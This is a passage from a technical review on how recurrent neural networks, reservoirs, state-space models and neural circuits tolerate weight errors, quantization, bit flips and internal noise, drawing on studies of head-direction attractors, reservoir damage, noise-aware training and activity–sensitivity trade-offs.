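A brain could also keep correcting its weights. When the eyes drift, the image slides across the retina, which shows the size and direction of the error. Drift back towards the centre means the feedback in the integrator is too weak, and drift outwards means it is too strong. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* suggests that such signals could reach the cerebellum, a brain region involved in learning movements, and guide the tuning of the integrator.

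Neurons might also correct themselves without an error signal. Ságodi and colleagues cite a 2003 proposal by Renart, Song and Wang for homeostatic scaling, in which each neuron strengthens or weakens its incoming synapses to keep its long-term average activity steady. On an irregular ring, the bump tends to settle at the most excitable neurons. Scaling would make those neurons less excitable and so reduce the drift towards them.

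Irregular wiring may also be less harmful than it looks. *Symmetries and Continuous Attractors in Disordered Neural Circuits* builds networks directly from the measured responses of head-direction cells. Their weights appear disordered, yet the networks have nearly continuous attractors, and the symmetry of a classical ring reappears in the eigenvalues of the weight matrix. Yad and Nabila cite similar evidence of hidden symmetries in the fly's compass. Such symmetry would explain how an irregular circuit can hold a heading, but changes to individual synapses could still break the symmetry.

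Finally, an animal can correct the stored value instead of the weights. Yad and Nabila analysed recordings from the compass neurons of 15 flies and measured how the gap between the bump and the fly's actual heading changed over time. Over 40 seconds, the gap typically changed by about one full turn in darkness and about a third of a turn with a bright visual cue. The recordings include periods when the flies were turning, so much of the error may come from adding up turns incorrectly. When the researchers looked only at periods without turning, they had usable data from nine flies and could not establish that the compass drifted faster in darkness.

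## Lost connections, rounded weights and analog hardware

The compass networks failed when all their weights changed by the same percentage, but other weight errors are less uniform. Brains lose individual neurons and synapses, and a chip may store a weight inaccurately, read it slightly differently each time, or round it to save memory. The harm such an error does depends heavily on whether it stays the same from one step to the next.

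### Errors that repeat

Suppose a unit holds the value 1 for 100 steps through 100 parallel feedback connections. Each has a weight of 0.01, so the total feedback is exactly 1.

| Weight error | Total feedback | Value after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One connection lost | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Every weight off by a fixed, random 10% | Typically 0.99 or 1.01 | 0.37 or 2.7 |
| Every weight off by a new, random 10% at each step | Varies around 1 | Typically 0.9 to 1.1 |
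| Every weight rounded to a multiple of 0.0003 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

Fresh noise does the least harm because it makes the feedback sometimes too strong and sometimes too weak, so the errors partly cancel. In the other three cases, the unit multiplies its state by the same wrong number 100 times. Rounding changes each weight by only 1 per cent, but identical weights all round in the same direction, so their errors do not cancel.

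In a larger network, the error in the final state is approximately

δh(T) ≈ Σₖ Φ(T,k) D(k) δW(k) h(k)

where δW(k) is the weight error at step k and Φ(T,k) is the product of the Jacobians from step k to the end. If δW is constant and the activity is steady, the terms all have the same sign and add up. The total then builds up like the effect of a constant input error, whereas fresh noise builds up like independent random errors. If the activity keeps changing sign, even a fixed weight error partly cancels, so slow memories suffer most.

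An error in a readout weight affects each output once and never enters the state, unless the output feeds back into the network.

### Removing one neuron from a reservoir

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues trained chaotic reservoirs of 1,000 neurons to produce a jagged wave. They used FORCE, which adjusts the readout weights while the network runs and feeds the output back to suppress the chaos. They kept only networks with an average error below 0.01, then silenced one neuron at a time, which raised the average error to 0.79, or 61 per cent of the wave's amplitude. Two variants, one with a separate feedback network and one with trained recurrent weights, did about as badly.

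In the basic design of 1,000 neurons, each neuron receives about 100 connections with random signs. Their effects largely cancel, so the total input is typically only about ten times as large as a single contribution. Losing one neuron therefore changes the input to about 100 others by roughly 10 per cent at every moment. In a network of 10,000 neurons with the same density of connections, the change would still be about 3 per cent, which may explain why larger reservoirs helped so little. Even with 10,000 neurons, silencing one raised the average error to 0.5.

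Vincent-Lamarre, Lajoie and Thivierge also tested innate training, which makes a network return to a chosen trajectory after a disturbance. The network had to produce a peak one second after a brief input. In *Extreme sensitivity of reservoir computing to small network disruptions* (2015), they reported that timing became random after the network lost about 1.5 per cent of its neurons or 0.5 per cent of its recurrent synapses. In the full paper of 2016, losing fewer than ten of 1,000 neurons was enough. Removing up to 1 per cent of the recurrent synapses did about as much harm as removing up to 100 per cent of the readout connections.

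The damaged networks may have lost less than these results suggest. The 2015 abstract described their trajectories as unreliable, but the 2016 paper found that a damaged innate network followed a new trajectory that was still repeatable across trials, so the readout was decoding the wrong trajectory. Retraining about a tenth of the readout connections restored performance, though a brain with many readouts would have to retrain all of them. The researchers also ran all their simulations without noise. Laje and Buonomano trained their networks with noise, and such networks might tolerate damage better.

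### Is concentrated damage really worse?

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues reported in 2016 that removing 1 per cent of the synapses did far more harm than changing every synapse by 1 per cent, although the total change in weight was the same. They concluded that the distribution of the damage matters more than its amount.

Much of this difference could come from measuring disturbances by the sum of absolute weight changes. When inputs have random signs, the typical error in a neuron's total input depends on the square root of the sum of squared weight changes. If a fraction p of the weights is removed, this square root is √p times what it would be if all the weights were removed, but if every weight changes by a fraction p, it is only p times that value. For p = 0.01, removal is therefore ten times as large a disturbance.

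Their analysis of eigenvalues fits this explanation. They measured how far damage moved the eigenvalues of a random weight matrix and compared this with the distance between two unrelated random matrices. Removing about 5 per cent of the synapses was enough to move the eigenvalues that far, as was changing every synapse by 15 to 20 per cent. By the squared measure, these disturbances are nearly equal, at 22 per cent of the matrix for the removal and 15 to 20 per cent for the change to every synapse. The finding that a reservoir cannot spare a few neurons still holds, but the location of the damage may have little to do with it.

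### Driving the reservoir with oscillations

To fix this, the researchers drove the reservoir continuously with a set of oscillators. A single oscillator repeats too soon to time a long pattern, but several with different periods take much longer to return to the same combination of phases. Oscillators with periods of 400 and 500 milliseconds, for example, realign only every 2,000 milliseconds. A signal at the start of each trial resets the oscillators to the same phases. Training changes only the readout.

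In the timing task, this network could lose about 75 of its 1,000 neurons before its timing became random. In the wave task, losing one neuron left an average error of 0.05. The oscillators help because damage to the reservoir does not affect them, so every remaining neuron still receives a correct signal. They also suppress chaos, as other strong inputs can.

The tests damaged only the reservoir, so they do not show how well the network would tolerate faulty oscillators. A 5 Hz oscillator running 1 per cent fast would have a phase error of 18 degrees after one second. *Oscillations enhance time-series prediction in reservoir computing with feedback* (2024) identifies the original design's lack of output feedback as another weakness, and adds this feedback so that the network can learn very long intervals and predict chaotic signals.

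Dividing the reservoir into modules also limited the damage, because an error stayed mostly within one module. But replacing even a few per cent of the connections within modules with connections between them reduced the benefit, and Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues consider modules this isolated unrealistic for a brain. *Neuromorphic hierarchical modular reservoirs* reports that nesting modules within larger modules improves performance near the onset of chaos, but not significantly when the networks include negative weights.

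### Could the cortex be a reservoir?

Healthy brains routinely lose neurons and synapses without dramatic effects. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues therefore wrote in 2015 that their results "cast doubt on the validity of a large class of models". The 2016 paper claims only that firing-rate networks of the kinds tested are unlikely to produce reliable trajectories without continuing input.

The narrower claim is better supported. In a task that required remembering three separate bits, damaged networks kept much of their ability, since a readout only has to tell a few states apart. A cortical reservoir that classifies continuing input would also be less vulnerable to damage than one that generates a precise pattern without input. The experiments count most strongly against theories in which a fixed readout decodes a long, self-generated pattern from a chaotic network. Anyone defending such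 a theory has to explain how the brain repairs the trajectory or the readout, and cannot just point to the brain's size.

### A reservoir built from a worm's wiring

Real neural wiring is not random, so it might make a more robust reservoir. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, built reservoirs from a map of the 297 neurons of *C. elegans*, a small worm. They tested whether performance depended on hyperparameters, the settings a designer chooses before training, but did not damage trained networks.

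Each reservoir ran with 96 combinations of spectral radius, leak rate, input strength and bias. The researchers measured its memory for past inputs and its ability to separate and transform them. To measure sensitivity to the settings, they divided the standard deviation of each score by its mean. The worm's network was relatively insensitive. Shuffling its connections or weights improved its average performance but made it more sensitive. Reservoirs with equal numbers of positive and negative connections tended to perform best and vary most.

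This trade-off may be partly a product of the method. Setting the spectral radius to 1, for example, means halving the weights of a network whose original radius is 2 and doubling those of a network whose radius is 0.5. The high-performing networks started with smaller radii, so rescaling left them with stronger weights. Churchland and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the wiring from that of the rescaling. They also had to assign signs at random to 1,864 of the 3,604 connections, because the database did not predict whether those were excitatory or inhibitory.

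Low variation is not always desirable, because a reservoir can also achieve it by performing poorly at every setting, as networks with only positive, equal weights did. The study suggests that the worm's wiring could make a reservoir easier to set up, but it does not suggest that a damaged worm network would keep working.

### Rounding the decay and the state

Quantization, which rounds numbers to fewer bits, reduces the memory and energy a network needs. In *Quantizing Small-Scale State-Space Models for Edge AI*, Zhao, Torchet and colleagues (2025) rounded different parts of small S4D networks that read handwritten digits one pixel at a time. S4D is a simplified relative of S4 in which each coordinate of the state has its own decay and rotation. Rounding either the decay matrix or the state to 8 bits after training already caused a large loss of accuracy, while the input and output matrices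 worked with only 4 bits.

If the correct decay factor is a and the stored one is a + δ, the error in the trace of an input after n steps is approximately

n aⁿ⁻¹ δ

The effect of an error δ in a recurrent weight a = 0.99 grows to about 37δ after 100 steps, then fades. The same error in an output weight changes the output by δ times the state, however long the sequence is.

Rounding can also turn a fading memory into a permanent one. With 8 bits, a simple scheme stores numbers between −1 and 1 as multiples of 1/127. The two largest values are 1 and about 0.992, so a decay factor of 0.997 becomes exactly 1. In S4D, the factors are complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are rounded separately, which can push their magnitude above 1. The state then grows without limit. Zhao and colleagues clipped the state at 50 to prevent this. Even with 512 parallel state-space units per layer instead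 of 16, 8-bit accuracy stayed below the 16-bit level.

Rounding the state can stop it from decaying even when the decay factor is exact. Suppose the state should shrink by 1 per cent per step and is now 49 on an integer scale that ends at 127. The next value should be 48.51, which rounds back to 49, so the state stays at 49. A slow memory needs a fine scale because each step changes it so little.

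Quantization-aware training lets a network adapt to rounding. Each forward pass uses rounded values, but the gradient calculation ignores the rounding, and the update is applied to a full-precision copy of the weights. Ten more passes through the training data raised the accuracy of an 8-bit network from 40 to 96 per cent.

In *QS4D*, Siegel, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of network on small grey photographs from CIFAR-10, on Pathfinder (another test of long memory) and on spoken digits. The table shows how many bits each part needed to keep the additional error below 1 per cent. Except in the first column of results, they rounded only the part named.

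| Task | Rounding | Everything | Decay matrix | State | Step size | Output vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | After training | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Photographs | During training | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Pathfinder | After training | 16 | 13 | 7 | 16 | 2 |
| Pathfinder | During training | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Spoken digits | After training | 12 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Spoken digits | During training | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

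The parts that control memory usually needed the most precision, but when Siegel and colleagues rounded the spoken-digit network after training, its decay matrix needed no more bits than its output vector. Their figures for the state are approximate because they simulated its rounding indirectly, by rounding the input and the network's response to it.

The decay matrix needed fewer bits here partly because of how the network stores it. Zhao and colleagues rounded the decay factor itself, for example 0.995, whereas Siegel and colleagues rounded the underlying rate and the step size, whose product in this example is 0.005. A 10 per cent error in the rate changes the length of the memory by only about 10 per cent, and the factor stays below 1 as long as the rate has the right sign. The range of values the bits must cover also matters. *IMSSA* (2024) reports nearly full accuracy with 2 bits for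 the decay matrix when training restricted its values to a range of 1, but not when the range was 3 or 10.

These results come from small classifiers, so they do not show how many bits a large language model's recurrent layers need.

### Analog and neuromorphic chips

Some chips store each weight as the conductance of a tiny device and multiply by passing a current through it. This saves energy but introduces two kinds of error. When the chip writes a weight, the device settles at a slightly wrong value and stays there. Each time the chip reads the weight, electrical noise adds a new error.

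Siegel and colleagues simulated read noise in the recurrent part of their networks. As the noise increased, networks with high-precision weights lost accuracy quickly, while those trained with coarser rounding lost it more slowly, though some started from a lower accuracy. Adding the expected noise during training worked better than relying on coarse rounding, and it improved accuracy in networks with 4 to 6 bits. They then ran recurrent kernels on a chip with tantalum-oxide devices. The simulations cover only noise that changes with each read, so they don't show whether the networks tolerate fixed errors made when the weights are written.

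Neuromorphic chips often use spiking neurons, which fire only when their input reaches a threshold, so a large weight error may have no effect while a smaller one changes the neuron's behaviour. *Stochasticity and Robustness in Spiking Neural Networks* (Olin-Ammentorp, Beckmann and colleagues, 2019) analyses a neuron that adds up its input without leakage. If the threshold is 1 and each incoming spike adds 0.34, the neuron fires after three spikes. It still fires after three if the weight is 0.49, which is 44 per cent too high, but it needs a fourth if the weight is 0.33, which is only 3 per cent too low.

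Noise inside a neuron blurs the boundary between firing and not firing, so a small weight error only slightly changes the probability of firing. Olin-Ammentorp and colleagues trained networks to balance a pole and found that those with noisy neurons coped better with inaccurate weights, including errors of the size they expected from hafnium-oxide memory. But the noise also made the neurons less predictable, even when their weights were correct.

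Chip designers can also choose dynamics that need less precision. *Neuromorphic design of a rhythmic network* (2026) compares two small circuits in which neurons must fire in a fixed order. One uses neurons that oscillate, and the other uses neurons that rest until something triggers them. Over 400 simulated trials that randomly varied the neurons' conductances and synaptic time constants, the oscillating circuit soon failed as the variation increased, while the triggered one tolerated much larger changes. A designer who wanted to drive a reservoir with oscillators would need to check that the oscillators could tolerate manufacturing variation.

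An error that multiplies all the recurrent weights by the same factor is easier to correct. Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and dynamical strategies to prevent runaway excitation in reservoir computing*, added a controller that measures the reservoir's average activity and adjusts a gain g, which multiplies all the recurrent weights:

g(t) = g(t−1) exp(−ε(Ā(t) − α))

Here Ā is a running average of activity, α is the target and ε sets the speed of correction. Metzner and colleagues used this controller to keep strongly connected reservoirs out of saturation. If a fault made every recurrent weight 5 per cent too strong, the controller could lower g by about 5 per cent and restore the original dynamics. But it could not replace a lost connection or correct the weights if some were too strong and others too weak.

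### Flipped bits

A memory fault can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, and the damage depends on which bit flips. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) tested language models with 16-bit floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and further digits. On one set of yes-or-no questions, flipping the top exponent bit reduced a model's accuracy to 63 per cent, while flipping other bits left it between 80 and 93 per cent. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies a number smaller than 1 by 65,536 in this format, and by about 3 × 10³⁸ in bfloat16, which has more exponent bits. *RangeGuard* (2026) also identifies exponent bits as the main danger.

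An average can hide rare but severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials in which each eligible weight bit of a small 8-bit language model had a 0.03 per cent chance of flipping. The flips had little effect in most trials, but in 26 they made the model's predictions extremely poor.

These tests used Transformers, along with one image classifier in *RangeGuard*, so they do not measure the effect of recurrence. In a recurrent network, a flipped bit in the state disturbs the computation once, while a flipped bit in a weight acts at every step until the system reloads the weight. A tanh unit would bring a huge state error back below 1 at the next update. A linear state-space layer has no such limit. With a decay factor of 0.99, an error of 10³⁸ would take about 8,700 steps to fall below 1. Clipping the state at 50, as Zhao and colleagues did for another reason, would reduce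 this to about 390 steps.

Flipping even the least significant bit of a decay factor can cause a serious error. On the 8-bit scale above, flipping the last bit of 126/127 gives 127/127, or exactly 1, so a memory that should halve every 88 steps becomes permanent. Flipping the largest bit after the sign gives 0.49, and the memory halves in about one step. Protecting only the largest bits, which is sensible for many weights, would therefore not prevent the first of these errors.

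### Training for inaccurate weights

Noise-aware training exposes a network to weight errors in advance. For each batch of examples, the program adds a new random error to every weight, usually in proportion to the weight's size, and runs the network. It calculates the gradient with these noisy weights and applies the update to the clean ones. Training gradually moves the network towards weights whose exact values matter less.

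The errors should last as long in training as they will in use. For fixed errors, the program has to keep the same randomly drawn errors throughout each sequence. If it draws new ones at every step, they partly cancel, and training never includes the build-up that will occur on the chip. *Decoupling the clocks of learning and computing in spiking neural networks* (2026) uses new weight noise for every batch but keeps the mismatched time constants of each simulated chip fixed through training and testing. Keeping them fixed lets the network adapt to one particular chip. A manufacturer that wants to put the same weights on every chip has to test them on errors that were not used in training, as the paper does with 20 simulated chips in some of its tests.

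Training cannot always find a good solution. Suppose the one-unit memory has to output 1 after 100 steps, with a fixed random error of 1 per cent in its weight and an unchanged readout. With an average weight of 1, the expected squared error is about 4.8, because upward errors grow so fast. Erasing the value would give a squared error of only 1. The best average weight, about 0.985, reduces the expected squared error to 0.62 but typically retains only 23 per cent of the value. The compass networks trained with noise similarly lost precision to gain tolerance. To avoid this trade-off, the designer would have to change how the network stores the value.

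Instead of adding random errors, Büchel, Faber and Muir (2021), in *Network insensitivity to parameter noise via adversarial regularization*, trained networks against weight changes chosen to do the most damage. Each update has four stages:

1. Copy the network and add a small random change to the copy's weights.
2. Calculate how the difference between the two networks' outputs depends on each of the copy's weights.
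3. Move those weights in the direction that increases the difference, within a limit proportional to each weight's size, and repeat several times.
4. Add the final difference, multiplied by a chosen factor, to the ordinary training loss, and update the original network.

This method resembles TRADES, but the attack changes the weights instead of the images. Büchel and colleagues tested the method on recurrent spiking networks for speech and heart recordings, and on an image classifier without recurrence. Networks trained this way resisted deliberately chosen weight changes better than networks trained by other methods, but were only about as robust to random changes. Manufacturing errors are usually random, so ordinary noise-aware training, which avoids the repeated attack calculations, may be the better choice for many chips. Training against worst-case changes is more useful if someone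 might tamper with the weights.

Büchel and colleagues could prove robustness only for very small weight changes, and they did not test the effects of rounding or of errors in time constants. Errors in time constants are important in recurrent networks because a neuron's time constant sets how quickly it forgets, so the error repeats at every step.

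## Internal noise and the cost of resisting it

Neurons and analog circuits also add process noise, a new random disturbance to the network's state at every moment. The recurrent weights act on this noise just as they do on the signal, so how much of it reaches the output depends on its direction as well as its size.

Consider a linear network in continuous time, with time measured in units of the time constant:

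dh/dt = A h + b u + η, y = cᵀ h

Here A = W − I, u is the input, b holds the input weights, c holds the readout weights, and η is independent noise of strength σ in every unit. A small nudge δ to the state changes the output a time s later by q(s) · δ, where

q(s) = e^(Aᵀs) c

The vector q(s) is the readout sensitivity, which lists how strongly each unit influences the later output. Independent nudges add their variances, so the noise in the output at time τ has variance

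σ² ∫₀^τ |q(s)|² ds

The effect of noise depends strongly on its direction, as shown by the matrix W = [0.5, 10; 0, 0.5], which amplifies some errors despite its stable eigenvalues. If the readout takes the first unit's activity, then over a long run noise in that unit adds σ² to the output variance, while noise of the same strength in the second unit adds 200σ². If the readout takes the second unit's activity, noise in the first unit has no effect.

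### A lower limit on activity and sensitivity

Qian and Pehlevan used the linear network to work out what it costs to keep this noise small. In their task, a brief pulse of size z arrives at time 0 and the network has to output z at time τ. The output at other times does not matter. For a pulse of size 1, the state without noise is h(t) = e^(At) b, and the sensitivity of the final output to a nudge at time t is q(τ−t). The dot product of the two is

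q(τ−t) · h(t) = cᵀ e^(A(τ−t)) e^(At) b = cᵀ e^(Aτ) b = 1

The product does not depend on the time t and equals 1 throughout the delay. After the pulse, the final output depends only on the current state, so the network has to amplify a small state over the rest of the run, and it amplifies the noise too. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' norms, so if the activity has a norm of 0.1, the sensitivity must have a norm of at least 10.

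To get a result for the whole run, let E_x be the integral of |h(t)|² from time 0 to infinity, and E_q the integral of |q(s)|² over the same range. E_x measures the total activity, and E_q measures how much the output would fluctuate if the network ran with noise indefinitely. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral version of the rule about lengths, gives

τ² = (∫₀^τ q(τ−t) · h(t) dt)² ≤ ∫₀^τ |q|² dt × ∫₀^τ |h|² dt ≤ E_x E_q

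The last step holds because extending the integrals to infinity can only increase them.

A single unit with decay rate a provides a check. For the output to equal 1 at time τ, the activity has to start at e^(aτ). Then E_x = e^(2aτ)/(2a) and E_q = 1/(2a), so

E_x E_q = e^(2aτ)/(4a²)

This is smallest at a = 1/τ, where it equals e²τ²/4, or about 1.85τ². The table shows the values for a delay of 10 time constants.

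| Decay rate a | Activity E_x | Sensitivity E_q | E_x E_q / τ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 37 | 25 | 9.3 |
| 0.05 | 27 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 37 | 5 | 1.85 |
| 0.3 | 672 | 1.7 | 11.2 |

A slow unit accumulates noise and stays active long after the readout. Noise decays quickly in a fast unit, but the stimulus does too, so at a = 0.3 the activity has to start at 20 to end at 1. Between a = 0.05 and a = 0.3, every reduction in sensitivity to noise requires more activity.

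The middle step of the inequality also sets a lower bound on the noise at the readout. If the squared activity averages 1 over the delay, the output variance is at least σ²τ. Doubling the delay without raising the average squared activity therefore doubles this minimum.

### Persistent modes and amplifying chains

Weights use resources too, since larger synapses take more to build and maintain. Qian and Pehlevan therefore minimised the activity plus λ times the sum of the squared recurrent and input weights, with the length of the readout vector fixed at 1. Without that restriction, a network could make its activity arbitrarily small by increasing its readout weights.

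When the penalty on weights is strong (large λ) and the delay is longer than one time constant, the best network has a single pattern of activity that hardly decays, much like a line attractor. The stimulus enters along this pattern, and the readout takes its value from it. Qian and Pehlevan calculate that gradient descent from small weights also finds this solution if something stops the feedback from exceeding 1. Without this limit, training for a delay of more than two time constants gives an unstable network.

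When activity is instead penalised heavily (small λ), the best networks stay almost silent until just before the readout. A chain can do this if each unit drives the next more strongly than its own activity decays. The stimulus enters as a very small disturbance, grows as it passes along the chain, and reaches the last unit at about time τ. The activity cost of a network of N units is at least τ/N, and a strongly amplifying chain gets down to about πτ/N. With 30 units, the chain's cost is roughly 0.1τ, compared with 2.7τ for the best single unit. A network of damped oscillations that mostly cancel until time τ does about as well, so a chain is not required. The networks that Qian and Pehlevan found by numerical optimisation resembled chains with some added feedback.

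Noise also grows along the chain. In a chain of ten units where each connection is twice as strong as the decay rate, the noise variance at the output over a long run is about 66,000 times what the last unit would have on its own. Most of that variance comes from noise in the early units, whose activity is so small that a recording might miss it.

Qian and Pehlevan then added γ times E_q to the cost, which penalised sensitivity directly. As the penalty on weights approached zero, the optimised networks came close to the lower limit, with an activity cost of about √γ τ and a sensitivity of about τ/√γ. For γ = 0.01, these are 0.1τ and 10τ. To reach the limit exactly, the activity and the sensitivity would have to stay proportional to each other throughout the delay, and the activity would have to stop immediately afterwards. A single persistent unit can meet the first condition but not the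 second.

### Absolute noise and signal-to-noise ratio

E_q measures noise on an absolute scale, which suits a task that fixes the size of the output. Amplification looks much better by another common measure, the signal-to-noise ratio. Qian and Pehlevan cite earlier work by Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky in which amplifying networks with well-chosen input weights had the best memory by that measure. If the stimulus can enter at full strength, it grows along the whole chain, while noise that enters partway grows less.

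But the trade-off does not disappear. If the network outputs g times the stimulus, the constant dot product becomes g instead of 1, and the same steps give

signal variance / noise variance ≤ (1/(σ²τ²)) ∫₀^τ |h|² dt

for stimuli with a variance of 1. The gain g has cancelled. Amplification can therefore improve the ratio only up to a ceiling that the activity sets, whatever the size of the output. The choice of measure affects which networks look fragile, but a linear network still needs activity to resist noise.

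Both versions assume that the noise has the same strength however active the units are. If noise falls when neurons fire less, the penalty for a quiet network is smaller than the formula implies. Qian and Pehlevan also acknowledge that their task involves only one stored value, and that deviations from a normal level of activity may matter more to a brain's function than total activity. It is also unclear how neurons would learn the connections of an amplifying chain. Small weights have an obvious local mechanism, the slow decay of each synapse.

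### Nonlinear networks can correct some errors

The lower limit depends on the network being linear, because the same matrix then carries forward both the stored value and any error in it. A nonlinear network can preserve the value while removing the error. For example, the tanh unit with a weight of 1.1 keeps its stored value while small errors die out. After 50 steps, an early error has almost no effect, so the product of activity and sensitivity is close to zero. The unit avoids the limit by storing only one of two values.

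Qian and Pehlevan trained networks of 80 tanh units to remember whether a stimulus was +1 or −1 and then briefly output the answer. Networks trained mainly to keep their weights small stored the answer in two stable states. When the penalty on weights fell below a critical value, these states disappeared, and the networks instead produced a burst of activity timed for the readout. The networks with the least activity made the largest errors under noise, and sensitivity was roughly inversely related to activity. No theorem guarantees this relationship for nonlinear networks. The penalty on activity also pushed the networks away from the stable states that could have corrected errors.

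### Small patterns with large effects in premotor cortex

If a brain limits its activity by amplifying weak signals, the patterns that dominate a recording may influence behaviour less than patterns that are barely visible in it. Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues found signs of this in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a premotor area, of mice (*Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, 2025). The mice heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds, and then licked to the left or right.

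The researchers fitted recurrent networks to the average activity of 7,884 neurons, with one unit for each neuron. Three directions in the activity tracked the tone, the coming choice and the movement, and they called everything else residual. The model they analysed in most detail had these three directions and seven residual ones.

A push along the choice direction early in the delay mostly died away, even though activity in that direction predicted the animal's decision well. The network became more sensitive to such pushes later in the delay. Pushes along a few of the residual directions often reversed the choice, although each of these directions accounted for only 1 to 4 per cent of the variance. These pushes grew for a while by spreading through about ten directions, and then the network settled into the state for one choice or the other.

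Disturbing individual units had similar results. Pushing the 20 to 30 units most closely tied to an influential residual direction reversed the choice. These units fired at about 4 spikes per second during the delay, and their rates differed by only 0.3 spikes per second between left and right trials. The units most closely tied to the choice direction fired at 14 spikes per second, and their rates differed by 15. Disturbing those units reduced the difference between left and right, but it recovered after a tenth of a second.

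All these disturbances took place in the fitted network, not in the mice. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues report that the results agree with earlier experiments that used light to stimulate chosen neurons, and those experiments are more direct evidence. In one control, pushes in directions outside the model's ten had no effect. The design largely guaranteed this result, because the model's recurrent connections transmit activity only along those ten directions.

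Qian and Pehlevan tested whether pressure to limit activity could produce the same pattern. They trained networks of 128 units to match only the choice signal from the recordings, with 20 networks for each combination of seven weight penalties and three levels of process noise. The training window ended a tenth of a second after the cue to lick, and the next half-second served as a test. The signal faded too fast in networks with the strongest pressure to limit activity, while those with the strongest pressure to keep weights small kept it constant when it should have declined. Networks also needed noise in training to hold the choice when the cue came late or not at all.

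An intermediate penalty on activity, combined with noise, gave the best match, including residual directions that could reverse the choice. The pattern could plausibly come from pressure to save activity, but other pressures might produce it too. The comparison is also indirect, because the reversals were compared with those in another model.

### Rescaling neurons without changing the task

Even with the lower limit on E_x E_q, a gain in robustness may not require more activity or less accuracy. *Synaptic balancing* (Stock, Harvey and colleagues, 2021) describes a learning rule that reduces sensitivity to noise while leaving the network's output exactly the same. It works for units such as ReLU, where doubling the input doubles the output. If a neuron's incoming weights all double and its outgoing weights all halve, the neuron becomes twice as active but has the same effect on the rest of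 the network.

This rescaling makes no difference without noise, but it changes how a disturbance of fixed size spreads. Stock and colleagues measure sensitivity as the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, averaged over the states the network visits. Each synapse contributes its squared weight times the mean squared slope of the sending neuron. For each neuron, the rule adds up these contributions separately for incoming and outgoing synapses. If the incoming total is larger, the incoming weights shrink and the outgoing weights grow. This continues until the two totals are equal for every neuron.

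For example, suppose two linear units drive each other with weights of 2 and 0.125. Making one unit's activity four times as large relative to the other's changes both weights to 0.5. The sum of the squared weights falls from about 4.02 to 0.5, but their product stays the same, so the eigenvalues do too.

The rule needs only information available at each neuron and its synapses, and it always settles if a path of connections leads from every neuron to every other. In a pure chain, it would keep weakening the connections without reaching a balance. Stock and colleagues also prove that a network trained to a minimum with a penalty on its squared recurrent weights already satisfies a similar balance condition, so the rule may have little to improve in such a network.

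Synaptic balancing is compatible with the result of Qian and Pehlevan for two reasons. First, E_x E_q ≥ τ² is only a lower limit, and the product can be far above it in a badly scaled network. Suppose two linear neurons have activities of 10 and 0.1 at some moment, and the final output's sensitivities to them are 0.05 and 5. The dot product is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as the task requires. Rescaling the neurons divides the first activity by 10 and multiplies its sensitivity by 10, and does the reverse for the second, so both activities become 1 and both sensitivities become 0.5. The dot product is still 1, but the squared activity has fallen from about 100 to 2 and the squared sensitivity from about 25 to 0.5. The activity and sensitivity vectors now point in the same direction, so no further rescaling can reduce the squared size of one without increasing that of the other.

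Second, the two results concern different quantities. Stock and colleagues minimise the effect of a disturbance on the state's immediate rate of change, whereas E_q measures the disturbance's effect on the output over the whole delay. If every neuron becomes twice as active and the readout weights halve, their measure does not change, but E_x rises fourfold and E_q falls to a quarter. Stock and colleagues treat the effect of noise on the output as a separate trade-off, which their rule does not resolve.

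### Correcting a push along the readout

The readout weights also influence which errors a network learns to correct. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) write the output as

output = ρ × (length of the readout vector) × (length of the state vector)

where ρ is the correlation between the two vectors. Training with noise keeps the activity at a similar size in different networks. With small readout weights, ρ therefore has to be large to produce enough output, which means that the dominant patterns of activity lie along the readout. Schuessler and colleagues call such a network aligned. With large readout weights, ρ has to be small, and the dominant patterns are nearly perpendicular to the readout. They call this kind of network oblique.

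They trained both kinds of network on five tasks from neuroscience. In one, the network had to produce a rotating signal in either direction. Reconstructing the output from the two largest patterns of activity captured 99 per cent of its variance in an aligned network but only 0.5 per cent in an oblique one, which needed eight patterns for a good reconstruction.

The researchers then pushed the state once along the readout. The oblique network's output jumped much further at first because the network had larger readout weights, but the output later returned to its original rhythm. The aligned network's output remained out of step. A push along the largest patterns permanently shifted the rhythm of both networks.

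The positive feedback that keeps the activity going explains this. In both kinds of network, it runs along the largest patterns of activity. A push along the readout of an aligned network enters the feedback loop and persists, while in an oblique network it mostly misses the loop. Training with noise also adds negative feedback along the readout, which cancels fluctuations without disturbing the main rhythm. For instance, if activity in one direction normally decays at rate 1, negative feedback that raises the rate to 10 cuts the long-run noise variance there to a tenth.

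This correction takes time to develop. According to the analysis by Schuessler and colleagues, a network with large readout weights first learns a solution that noise easily upsets, and only later becomes stable and oblique. The correction also takes time to act, so a push just before the readout still does its full damage. Because the negative feedback would erase any lasting information in the directions it corrects, the network has to hold that information in other directions. Pushes there can still do lasting harm, much as residual pushes did in the model of the mouse cortex.

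Schuessler and colleagues looked for the same distinction in recordings from monkeys. The correlation between the activity and the estimated readout was 0.04 to 0.07 when the monkeys turned a pedal by hand and 0.13 when they made other arm movements. It was 0.17 to 0.23 when they controlled a cursor through a brain–computer interface, where the experimenters had usually chosen readout weights that matched the dominant patterns. The order fits the theory, but the differences are much smaller than in the simulations. The figures are also harder to compare because some recordings were averaged over many trials and others were single trials. The analysis did not test whether the monkeys' brains corrected pushes along the readout.

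### Storing a value in a transient oscillation

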